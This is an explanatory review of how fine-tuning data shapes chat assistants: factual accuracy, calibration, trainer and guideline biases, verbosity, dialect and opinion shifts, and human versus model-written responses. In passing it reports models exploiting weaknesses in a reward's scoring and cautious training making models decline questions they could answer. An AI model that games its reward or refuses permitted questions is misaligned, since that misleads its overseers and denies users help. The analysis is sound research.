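If a trainer relies on a document, the project can include it in the prompt, so that the demonstration teaches the model to answer from a source. In a pilot study by Lin and colleagues, putting documents in the prompt raised the pretrained model's score by about 16 points, while training on responses without their source documents lowered accuracy.

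The finished assistant then needs a way to find suitable documents for its users. Trainers also draw on far more knowledge than they could list, including common sense and experience. If they leave something out, the model may go back to guessing without any sign of a problem.

### Testing what the model knows

Another approach is to test the model before deciding on the response. When Gekhman and colleagues found that the model didn't know an answer, they replaced it with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this changed the results at the best stopping point as follows:

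| Responses to unknown training facts | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Wrong answers fell by more than half, but the model also gave fewer correct ones, so it was declining some questions it could have answered. OpenAI had reported that training ChatGPT to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Whether fewer wrong answers are worth the loss of some correct ones depends on the use. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a refusal, but in a pub quiz it is better to guess than to leave a question blank.

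Testing also takes a lot of computation. The model had to generate 170 answers for each fact and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. Long responses are harder to correct because one paragraph may mix facts the model learned in pretraining with facts it didn't, and someone would have to remove only the latter. Kang and colleagues expect this to be costly. Pretrained models also differ in which facts they have learned, so a developer who switched models would need to test the data again and rewrite some of the responses. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta nevertheless applied the general idea to Llama 3 by matching fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

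### Training on the model's own answers

Training a model on its own responses avoids teaching it unfamiliar facts, but doesn't remove mistakes it already makes. Selecting the more accurate responses helps. In the pilot study, the model scored 41.6 on FActScore after DPO on pairs of its own biographies ranked by that metric, and 37.9 after SFT on its own biographies.

The method can also make a model less helpful, because a pretrained model doesn't write as well for users as a person does. Lin and colleagues therefore used it only for factual prompts, which they had a fine-tuned model identify, and kept human responses for the rest. After preference training that also rewarded accuracy, their full method scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for standard training, and the judge's ratings showed no loss of helpfulness.

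### Rewarding calibrated answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cannot directly encourage calibration because it trains the model only on the trainer's words. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so it can penalise a bad guess.

Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for "I don't know", the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, the models increasingly declined to answer. In that case, guessing has a better expected score than declining only if the chance of being right, p, is above 60%, since 2p − 3(1 − p) is then positive.

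This works well when software can check the answer. For long responses, developers usually rely on a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a response is. A reward model has gaps in its knowledge too, and if it gives high scores to claims it can't check, training will encourage more of them. Kang and colleagues reduced this risk by training the reward model on responses from the same pretrained model it was built on. Most claims on unfamiliar subjects in those responses were wrong, so the reward model learned to score such claims low. The average share of true facts rose as follows:

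| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The improved models mostly gave fewer details about subjects they had little information about. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model made up a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote one sentence about short films with puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

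Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee calibration, however. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. OpenAI noted in its 2022 announcement that its reinforcement learning had no source of truth. A poorly chosen reward can also teach a model to hedge every sentence or exploit some other weakness in the scoring.

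### Feedback on the model's own attempts

Recent theory gives another reason to use the model's own responses. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that imitates an expert who, at each step, acts correctly with probability 1 − η and otherwise follows a noisy rule. The learner tries to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

If the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations, the number it needs can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where H is the number of steps in each demonstration and $\eta$ is the fraction of steps that are noisy. With noise on 1% of steps, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000. If the learner can instead make its own attempts and query the expert at each step, the number it needs grows much more slowly, at most with the square of H. In experiments on school mathematics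 and simple arithmetic, learning from feedback on the model's own attempts did much better than SFT when the expert was noisy.

For a human-written dataset, the nearest equivalent is having trainers correct an early model's responses, although they have to keep correcting new ones as the model changes. This also doesn't solve the problem OpenAI described. A trainer who replaces the model's wrong date with the right one from a reference book corrects the response but also gives the model another fact it may not have learned. The theory covers experts who make random mistakes, not experts who have information the learner lacks. Sriraman and colleagues mention the second case only as the subject of other research, giving the example of a person who can see more than the robot imitating them.

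## Which habits and biases do models take from their trainers?

Even trainers who get every fact right have opinions, habits of phrasing and assumptions about the reader, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them. Some come from the trainers' backgrounds. Others come from the guidelines, which can lead a whole team to write alike. A few very productive writers can also fill a dataset with their habits. The remedy depends on the source, since recruiting more widely does little good if all the new trainers copy the same sample answer.

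A model doesn't always learn the biases in its SFT data, and the biases it has may come from pretraining or preference data. The most useful studies therefore compare a model before and after SFT, but few of them use human-written chat demonstrations.

### The trainers' backgrounds

Two projects surveyed the people who wrote their demonstrations:

| | InstructGPT | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the survey | 19 of about 40 trainers | 270 of more than 13,500 volunteers |
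| Men | 50% | 89.1% |
| Age | 74% under 35 | median of 26 |

Ouyang and colleagues also asked about nationality and education. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who answered, and Americans 17%. About 89% had a university degree. Americans and Filipinos together make up only 39%, and Bangladesh is in South Asia, so the figures don't fit well with the researchers' description of the team as mostly from the US or Southeast Asia. The survey was voluntary and half the team didn't reply. Each respondent counts for about five percentage points, so the missing answers could change any of these figures.

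OpenAssistant announced its survey on the chat platform Discord and heard from about 2% of its contributors. Kilcher and colleagues warn that this favours people who use Discord and were active at the time. Active contributors were probably also more likely to answer, so the survey may describe the people who wrote most of the text better than it describes the volunteers as a whole.

Publicity affected who contributed to the dataset. English was the most common language because the project began among English-speaking machine learning enthusiasts. Spanish came second, which the researchers attribute to prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community who promoted the project.

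These surveys describe only the writers. Kilcher and colleagues gave a model trained on OpenAssistant data some tests of political leaning and found its answers more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, though they call the results very preliminary. The two assistants also started from different pretrained models and were trained differently, so the comparison can't show how the volunteers' own politics affected the answers. A better test would be to have two groups of trainers answer the same prompts, then fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model, one on each group's answers.

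Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the model fine-tuned from it, for social stereotypes. One test measures how strongly a model favours one version of a sentence over another, such as "his" over "her" in a sentence about a mechanic finishing a repair. InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on this test or on a larger one. Any stereotypes present before fine-tuning must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning on the work of a team with almost as many women as men did not remove them.

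A trainer's background can also matter more under some guidelines than others. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had people from four demographic groups label arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines. The level of bias in the labels varied widely between guidelines. The study concerns labels, not written responses, but it is a reason to doubt any claim about a group of trainers that ignores what they were asked to do.

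### The guidelines and their examples

Project guidelines usually include a few sample answers, and trainers may copy more from them than the project intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in 14 language-understanding benchmarks with examples written by crowd workers. The sample items in the instructions often followed recognisable patterns. Workers repeated these patterns in many of their own items, which made them too common in the finished datasets.

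Models learned this bias. Parmar and colleagues found that they struggled with examples that did not follow the patterns in the instructions. Benchmark scores also overstated the models' ability, because the workers who wrote the test questions had read the same instructions as those who wrote the training questions.

The closest test on conversations is *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, which examines two datasets in which trained assistants played the machine. In one, CCPE-M, the assistants had to find out a person's preferences. Their guidelines used the word "like", which then became too common in the dialogues. When the researchers replaced "like" with a phrase of the same meaning, the performance of a model trained to recognise preferences in these dialogues fell by 5.3 percentage points. It fell by 13.2 points on data from outside the collection. The first figure is better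 evidence about the guidelines, because outside data would have differed in other ways too.

In the second dataset, *Taskmaster-1*, which contains spoken and self-written dialogues, the order of the instructions influenced the order of the conversations. This effect was in the data, and the reported drops in performance concern only CCPE-M.

Unlike the CCPE-M model, a chat model has to write text as well as interpret it, but it could develop a similar weakness from the user turns in its demonstrations. If the brief says "ask the assistant to recommend a film you would like", many trainers will begin with "I like". The model then gets little practice responding to a user who writes "really into slow Korean thrillers atm". This can happen even though the model isn't trained to write the user's turns.

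Guidelines for writing the assistant's replies are meant to influence the model. Kilcher and colleagues observed that their trained models' responses were highly consistent with OpenAssistant's guidelines, though they give no figure. The instruction to present at least two viewpoints, for example, is a deliberate bias. An accidental feature of a sample answer, such as a closing offer of more help, can spread in the same way.

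Two rules in one project can also conflict. OpenAssistant told volunteers to warn users on risky subjects that a language model can make mistakes. The project also removed messages containing "as a large language model" to catch text copied from ChatGPT, so a volunteer who gave the required warning in those words could have lost the message.

### A few writers who supply most of the data

In OpenAssistant, a small number of volunteers wrote a significant share of the messages. Kilcher and colleagues think this probably gives those volunteers' values and interests too much weight, and say more research is needed to measure the effect. Writing by paid teams can be just as concentrated because the teams are small. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 trainers had split the 12,725 SFT examples equally, each would have written more than 300.

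*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested what such concentration does to a model. The researchers used three datasets written by crowd workers. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts, and CommonsenseQA has questions that need everyday knowledge. In MNLI, a worker reads one sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and ran three experiments.

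First, they added a code to each example identifying who wrote it. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. This suggests that writers have personal patterns that help a model answer their questions.

They then tested whether BERT could identify the writers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers, where 1 is perfect. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for one writer who had written 24% of the examples. On MNLI, its scores stayed below 0.5.

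Finally, they kept some writers entirely out of the training data and tested the model on those writers' examples. They compared the results with an ordinary random split of the same size:

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without the writer's code | Accuracy with it | Change on five groups of unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 12.4 to 23.3 points lower |
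| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | from 9.5 lower to 6.5 higher |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | from 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher |

To check whether some writers had only written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved between 10% and 30% of that person's examples into the training data while keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were only harder, adding a few of them should hardly have helped. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed examples of that person's way of writing. Accuracy changed only marginally on MNLI, which the researchers suggest is because MNLI is much larger and its examples are spread more evenly across writers.

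Models trained on these datasets clearly picked up the habits of individual writers. The effect of a dominant writer on chat assistants is still largely untested. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were only about three points less accurate on trainers they had not learned from, a much smaller drop than on OpenBookQA. But those models predicted choices between responses, and people's preferences may vary less than their writing does.

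There is reason to expect a stronger effect in SFT. BERT used a writer's habits only as clues to the right answer, while a chat model has to reproduce the writing itself. A model that fits its demonstrations perfectly would give a response x to a given prompt with probability

$$P(x) = \sum_w s_w\, P_w(x)$$

where $s_w$ is writer w's share of the demonstrations for prompts of that kind, and $P_w(x)$ is the probability that this writer would respond with x. If someone who opens every answer with "Great question!" wrote 24% of the data, and nobody else uses the phrase, the model would open about 24% of its answers that way.

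A writer's influence depends on their share of the examples for each kind of prompt. Someone who wrote 3% of a dataset but nearly all of its recipes could determine how the assistant talks about food, and a count of each writer's total examples would not reveal this.

### Long answers and stock phrases

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said that the model was often "excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI attributed these habits to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to training that optimized too hard for the reward model's score.

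OpenAI did not say whether the trainers' preference for long answers showed in their demonstrations or in their rankings. InstructGPT's demonstrations, which were part of ChatGPT's training data, were mostly too short to be a likely source, though the new dialogues may have been longer. But OpenAI's word "prefer" fits ranking better than writing, and other research also points to preference data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes verbosity as a well-known result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with models writing much longer answers that are not necessarily better. It cites earlier work that links this to a bias towards long responses in the preference data.

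The two kinds of training treat a habit differently. If a stock phrase appears in 1% of the demonstrations, a model that fits them well will use it in about 1% of its responses. Preference training can turn a slight liking for the phrase into constant use, as the method that Ouyang and colleagues published shows. They train the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a trainer would prefer the first. The chat model then learns to earn a high score, minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Leaving aside the pretraining text that the team mixed in, the ideal solution for two responses a and b to the same prompt is

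$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives a response, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability before this stage, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose trainers choose a response with the phrase over an equally good one without it 55% of the time. The difference in score is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the exponent is 0.20/0.02, or about 10, and the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of roughly 23,000. A phrase that appeared in 1% of the SFT model's responses would appear in 99.6% of the new model's. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, and few phrases suit every response equally well. But a preference too weak for a reviewer to notice could still make a model repeat itself.

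ChatGPT's reminders that OpenAI had trained it fit this explanation, since no rule explicitly required them but the people ranking responses liked them.

Demonstrations can lengthen answers too. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, SFT on human responses from OpenAssistant raised the total number of facts per biography, right and wrong, from about 29 to 48. But SFT on the model's own responses also raised it to about 40, so the human text accounts for perhaps 8 of the 19 extra facts. Even those may not reflect the volunteers' taste, since a progress bar under OpenAssistant's text box encouraged them to write more. The project did, however, tell those who ranked replies to ignore length and to mark down answers that buried the information in unnecessary detail. A developer can also lengthen answers deliberately by selecting the longest demonstrations.

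Researchers have traced other changes besides length to preference training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) summarizes earlier work, including studies in which preference training made models more assertive, less original, and less likely to establish mutual understanding with the user. SFT alone can teach smaller habits, such as how to punctuate Polish e-mails, though in that case later preference training brought back some English conventions.

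### Dialects and languages

Ryan and colleagues compared models at each stage of training, so their study is the best available evidence on which training stage several of these biases come from. They tested nine models: the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, four finished assistants that various developers had built on them, and versions of three of those assistants that had gone through SFT but not preference training. Meta has not released that version of the fourth assistant, Llama 2 Chat.

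The dialect test uses transcripts of a word game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gives hints about a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses. The researchers kept only games that the human players had won, cut each transcript just before the correct guess, and asked the model for the word.

The pretrained models did about equally badly in all three dialects, with an accuracy of roughly 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. SFT raised accuracy in every dialect but helped most with American English. The gains over pretrained Mistral, in percentage points, were:

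| Model after SFT | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

Preference training changed much less. It significantly improved one model's American results and had no significant effect on OpenChat. Across all the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before fine-tuning to 17.1 points after.

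The gap appears during SFT, but this doesn't prove that the demonstrations caused it. A model that wins 8% of its games has little room to do worse in one dialect than in another. Mistral may already have understood American English better, and SFT may have exposed the difference by teaching it to play. Testing the pretrained models on a game they play reasonably well would help separate the two explanations.

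Human trainers are also unlikely to be the only source of these biases. Mistral SFT was trained on UltraChat, a synthetic dataset, and OpenChat on a mixture that includes OpenAssistant. Any preference for American English in UltraChat came through the model that wrote its responses. The researchers used existing models instead of training their own, so they could not change one part of the training at a time.

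The results for other languages were more encouraging. Ryan and colleagues tested assistants in nine languages, including English, on reading comprehension and on finding answers in a passage. Most of the assistants were meant for English, yet fine-tuning often improved their results in other languages. It did not significantly worsen reading comprehension in any language.

The languages of the SFT data help explain the pattern. About 13% of the data for Tülu 2, one of the assistants, was not in English, although its developers had intended to use English. Most of the non-English data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and 11,441 examples came from OpenAssistant. After SFT on this mixture, the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages and at finding answers in six. Zephyr was trained on UltraChat, which was 99.9% English, and got significantly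 worse at finding answers in six languages.

Performance in Bengali fell in every case, by between 0.8% and 12.7% on the second test. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and UltraChat had none. These comparisons also involve different pretrained models and developers, so they support the explanation but don't prove it. They suggest that a modest number of demonstrations in a language can help, and that performance in a language almost absent from the data may fall while performance in others improves.

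### Opinions

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared the political opinions of pretrained and preference-trained models with those of 60 demographic groups in the US. Ryan and colleagues later extended the comparison to other countries, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. For each question, they measured how closely the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers matched the shares of people in each country who chose them.

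Fine-tuning moved the models towards American opinion. The next table shows how much more Meta's models agreed with Americans than with people in three other countries, where a negative number means less:

| Compared with | Llama 2, pretrained | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the US. The other assistants showed similar trends, and all of them went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans.

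The shifts are small, and the Llama 2 figures can't separate the effect of demonstrations from that of preference data. The evidence also doesn't support attributing the shifts simply to American trainers. The other three assistants moved in the same direction as Llama 2 Chat, but their preference data came from GPT-4. GPT-4 had learned from people's judgements, so human opinions could have reached these models indirectly. The opinions could also have come from OpenAI's guidelines or from the American text that dominates much of the web.

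Another experiment shows a bias that stayed in the reward model trained on the preference data. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the reward model behind the assistant Starling to score each of 181 countries as the answer. They ranked the countries by score on each question, then averaged each country's ranks over all the questions. The resulting order closely matched how favourably Americans rated countries in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023.

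Starling doesn't seem to have picked up this taste. Its own ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's and closely with those of the other Mistral models, including the pretrained one. The researchers conclude that Starling kept these opinions from pretraining because the preference training prompts didn't cover such questions.

This result limits what a developer can learn from auditing training data. A strong bias in the people or models that judge responses may have no effect on subjects that the prompts never raise. The same could be true of demonstrations, though the experiment didn't test them. For example, a trainer's views on foreign policy might matter little if the project covers only recipes and spreadsheets.

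### Reducing the bias

The most obvious remedy is to recruit more widely. The *Aya Dataset* did this by inviting people to contribute in many languages. The gains from Tülu's accidental multilingual data suggest that such examples are useful. The case is weaker for opinions, because no study above shows that a more varied team produces a model with more balanced views.

Wider recruitment also fails if the rules remove the differences it was meant to add. If a Nigerian trainer playing the user writes in Nigerian English, a reviewer applying a ban on grammatical errors might correct it to American English. Guidelines could allow dialect in users' messages but require standard language in responses.

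Limits on individual writers are easier to enforce. OpenAI kept at most about 200 prompts from each customer organization, and a project could set a similar limit on its trainers. If one person wrote 2,400 of 10,000 demonstrations, keeping only 500 of them would lower that person's share from 24% to about 6%, but it would discard 1,900 conversations that may have been among the best. Limiting how many demonstrations each person can contribute on a subject would discard fewer and would also keep one person from supplying all the recipes. OpenAssistant's settings limited each volunteer to eight unfinished tasks within a short period, but a volunteer could still write thousands of messages over several months.

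Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and test examples, and checking during collection how well a model does on new writers. A chat project could leave a few trainers out of the training data and test whether the model is much worse at predicting their responses than those of the trainers it learned from. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned particular people's habits, although it might also arise because the excluded trainers received harder prompts.

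*Don't Blame the Annotator* lists several ways earlier projects tried to reduce bias from guidelines. Some gave writers as little information as possible, to leave more to their imagination. Another gave workers immediate feedback about bias in their writing, and another had experts review the work repeatedly. A chat project can't withhold much information, because its trainers need to know how the assistant should behave. But it could show different sample answers to different groups of trainers, so that they all learn the same rule without seeing the same wording. Comparing the groups' responses would also show how much people copy from the samples.

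Published records would let outsiders look for these problems. Ryan and colleagues note that InstructGPT's paper reported its trainers' demographics, but most human-written preference datasets since then have not. Totals for a whole team would not be enough to repeat the experiments on individual writers, which would require an anonymous code for each message's writer and the version of the guidelines that person was following. In a team of 40, a nationality and an age might identify someone, so a project could publish the codes with the conversations and give personal details only as totals.

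## Are human-written responses still better than model-written ones?

Developers first paid people to write responses because no model could reliably write good ones. By 2023, this was less true. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's team compared 180 human-written examples with responses from the model it had fine-tuned on such data, and was surprised to find that the model's responses were often competitive with the human-written ones.

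The check was informal. Meta does not report how many of the model's responses were better, or whether the readers knew who had written each one. Even with an exact count, 180 examples would have given only a rough estimate. If the readers had preferred the model's response half the time, the 95% margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points. A model may match its trainers because it learns from all of them and tends to reproduce what their responses have in common, while any single trainer's response may contain a mistake that the others would not make.

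Meta then shifted its trainers towards preference data. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 times the number of demonstrations (27,540). Trainers still wrote the prompts, but instead of answering them, they chose between two responses from different versions of the model.

Meta trained reward models on these choices and used them to pick new training examples. The largest chat model wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring one. Meta also trained its smaller models on the selected responses. At this stage, people no longer wrote the training responses, but their earlier choices determined which responses scored well.

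The third version of the model learned only from the second version's responses, and as a result was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta says that adding the best responses from all previous versions solved the problem, but gives no figures.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also train on responses from a stronger model, which researchers call distillation. An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that open models that imitated proprietary ones picked up their style and followed instructions better, but fell short in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing the difference. However, the paper also concluded that a developer whose pretrained model is already as good as a competitor's could easily copy the competitor's behaviour without paying for expensive human-written data.

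Later work supports the warning about facts. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 8B on about 230,000 model-written examples from the humanities and social sciences:

| Area tested | Pretrained model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 31.95 | 60.01 |
| Emotional understanding | 25.10 | 51.31 |
| Following instructions | 31.18 | 47.70 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 76.89 | 77.86 |
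| World knowledge | 77.07 | 76.81 |

Writing scores almost doubled, while world knowledge stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining.

The warning has held up less well for mathematics, where a response can demonstrate a method as well as state a fact. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions of a Mistral model that learned from different answers to the same questions. The reference answers are the ones that came with each dataset, and people wrote most of those in GSM8K, the school mathematics set. The scores are percentages:

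| Source of the training answers | GSM8K | Algebra | Geometry | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 44.0 | 20.1 | 11.0 | 37.0 |
| Reference answers, reworded by a model | 51.1 | 23.1 | 12.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4 | 62.5 | 31.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 |
| Claude | 58.3 | 27.9 | 16.0 | 40.3 |

In mathematics, training on either model's answers worked much better than training on the reference answers. In programming, the reference answers ranked between Claude's and GPT-4's. Rewording the GSM8K solutions closed more than a third of the gap with GPT-4, so wording seems to matter a good deal, although the reworded solutions may also include extra steps. The reference answers were not necessarily the best people could write, since someone who knew a model would learn from their solution might have explained it more fully.

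### Human and model solutions to the same programming problems

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model from Cohere on solutions to the same set of programming problems. One version was trained on human-written solutions and the other on model-written ones. They compared the two on pass@1, the percentage of test problems a model solves on its first attempt. Averaged over three training runs, the version trained on model-written solutions came within one percentage point of the other.

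The researchers say human solutions still cover a wider range of approaches, but this variety made little difference to the scores. Other choices had larger effects in separate experiments. On the same problems, training on solutions that passed automatic tests gave a score 3 points higher than training on solutions that failed. Including more hard problems and fewer easy ones raised the score by 6 points.

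Checking the solutions was harder than generating them. A model also wrote the tests, and experienced programmers reviewed them for 300 Python problems. They judged only 21% of the test sets correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but missed some cases. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers, so the automatic check was discarding many good solutions. Requiring solutions to pass more of the model's tests also removed hard problems more often than easy ones.

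For code, a developer may get more value from paying programmers to choose problems and write tests than from paying them to write solutions, because software can check a solution by running it. It can't check an apology or career advice this way.

### Open-ended writing and conversation

Peng and colleagues compared human and model writing on subjects without a single right answer. They started with documents from the web, had a model clean up the text, and then had it write a prompt that each document might answer. For every prompt they compared three responses:

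- The cleaned-up document scored 50.75 on a set of quality criteria.
- An answer that the model wrote from the prompt alone scored 54.29.
- An answer that the model wrote with the document to hand scored 54.89.

On validation examples, which were held out of training, a model trained on the documents also made less confident predictions than one trained on the model's answers. But this comparison is unfair to human writers, because people wrote the documents for other purposes and a model invented the questions afterwards. A trainer given the same question would have answered it directly.

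The result is more useful as evidence about how to use human text. Training on answers the model wrote with access to the document gave an average score of 57.84 across eight areas, compared with 55.22 for answers written without it. With the document, the model could use its facts, details and tone while still answering the question.

For ordinary chat, the closest comparison is Lin and colleagues' experiment with OpenAssistant prompts, in which an AI judge rated models trained on human responses and models trained on the model's own responses almost equally helpful. No Robots and Dolly would also suit a direct test, because people wrote their responses as demonstrations. A developer could have a current model answer the same prompts, fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each set of responses, and ask people to compare the two models blind. None of the studies above did this. Developers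 often mix such datasets with others, as in Tülu 2, which combines No Robots with FLAN and WildChat, so the results can't isolate the effect of the human responses.

Comparing single responses can also miss problems that appear later in a conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports that ratings of model-written responses fell as the dialogues went on, while ratings of human-written ones stayed steady. The study evaluated the responses, not models trained on them. Still, developers have reason to check the tenth turn as well as the first before replacing human-written dialogues.

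### Prompts from people, responses from models

If models can write good responses, a developer might let them write the prompts too. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether model-written prompts work as well as human-written ones. They took the first message of each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic, which left 453,889 prompts. Two open models wrote new responses to these prompts.

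The researchers compared their data with Magpie, a family of datasets in which models write both sides. To make Magpie, its creators gave an assistant model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continued with a message of its own. Two comparisons on MT-Bench used the same number of examples and the same model to write the responses:

| Examples | Model that wrote the responses | Model-written prompts | Users' prompts |
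|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to the human prompts, but selection may explain part of them, since the researchers used a judge model to pick the best examples from their much larger set. OLMo 2 13B also scored higher overall when fine-tuned on the best Magpie dataset than on the new dataset of human prompts (6.85 against 6.49), probably because only the Magpie dataset had multi-turn conversations. The new dataset gave better results on the first turn but much worse results on the second.

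The same study shows how much the responding model matters. LMSYS-Chat-1M already contained responses from 25 models in use in 2023. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the best of these gave a score of 4.15, while training on responses from Llama 3.1 405B gave 6.82. This supports replacing old model responses with new ones, but the study included no human-written responses to compare them with. Its prompts also came from real users, and prompts invented by trainers might not work as well.

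### The PLLuM project's Polish examples

Most of these comparisons are in English, the main language of the models' pretraining text. The PLLuM project had to decide how far to rely on model-written responses in Polish. Pęzik and colleagues list three sources for its fine-tuning data:

| Source | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 38,106 | 49.1% |
| Converted from annotated texts, dictionaries and similar resources | 33,789 | 43.6% |
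| Model-written | 5,679 | 7.3% |

The "human-written" category here also includes conversations in which trainers corrected a model's responses, and thousands of examples they adapted from English datasets. For programming questions, trainers could consult a model's answer as long as they checked it thoroughly. Factual questions made up 43% of the human-written examples, text-writing tasks 25%, and conversations only 4%.

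The project limited model-written examples for several reasons. Many models' licences restrict using their output to train other models. Training on a model's output also passes on its biases, can leave a team dependent on other developers' models, and may contribute to model collapse.

Another concern was that GPT-4's Polish e-mails achieved their purpose but followed English habits of phrasing and punctuation. Pęzik and colleagues compare this to people carrying habits from their native language into a foreign one. Under the rules for dialogues, trainers had to avoid direct translations of English linking phrases, and those who adapted English examples could replace the people and places with Polish ones.

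Fewer than 100 examples, at most 0.13% of the training data, taught PLLuM's models to follow Polish e-mail conventions. These cover commas and capital letters, such as starting with a lowercase letter after a greeting that ends in a comma. The pretraining text included good guides to writing e-mails, but many of the actual e-mails broke the rules. The models had therefore seen both conventions, and the demonstrations showed them which one to use. A few dozen examples might not be enough to teach a model something it had never seen.

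Model responses also influence how people write demonstrations. Pęzik and colleagues note the paradox that human authors now have to learn the style of model responses, which has become a recognisable variety of language. Under PLLuM's guidelines, for example, a response to a request for ideas should have a short introduction and then a list, preferably with a brief explanation of each item. A comparison of two products should open with an introduction and close with a summary. Text written this way looks much like a chatbot's, so the advantage of human writing is more likely to lie in its idioms and local knowledge than in its structure.

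### What PLLuM's test scores measure

The project tested its models on the 600 questions about Polish language and culture mentioned earlier. Each row of the table starts from a different pretrained model:

| Pretrained model | Its developer's chat version | Fine-tuned on PLLuM's examples | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | Preference training added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 23.00 | 22.33 | 56.33 | 59.50 |
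| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.33 | 32.17 | 67.17 | 68.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.67 | 24.67 | 58.00 | 60.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.83 | 38.67 | 65.17 | 66.33 |

Most of the improvement came from continued pretraining on about 150 billion tokens of Polish text, which raised scores by 26.5 to 35 points. Preference training added only 1 to 3 points. The researchers suspect that longer answers explain part of this gain, because the scoring is based on expected words, which longer answers are more likely to contain.

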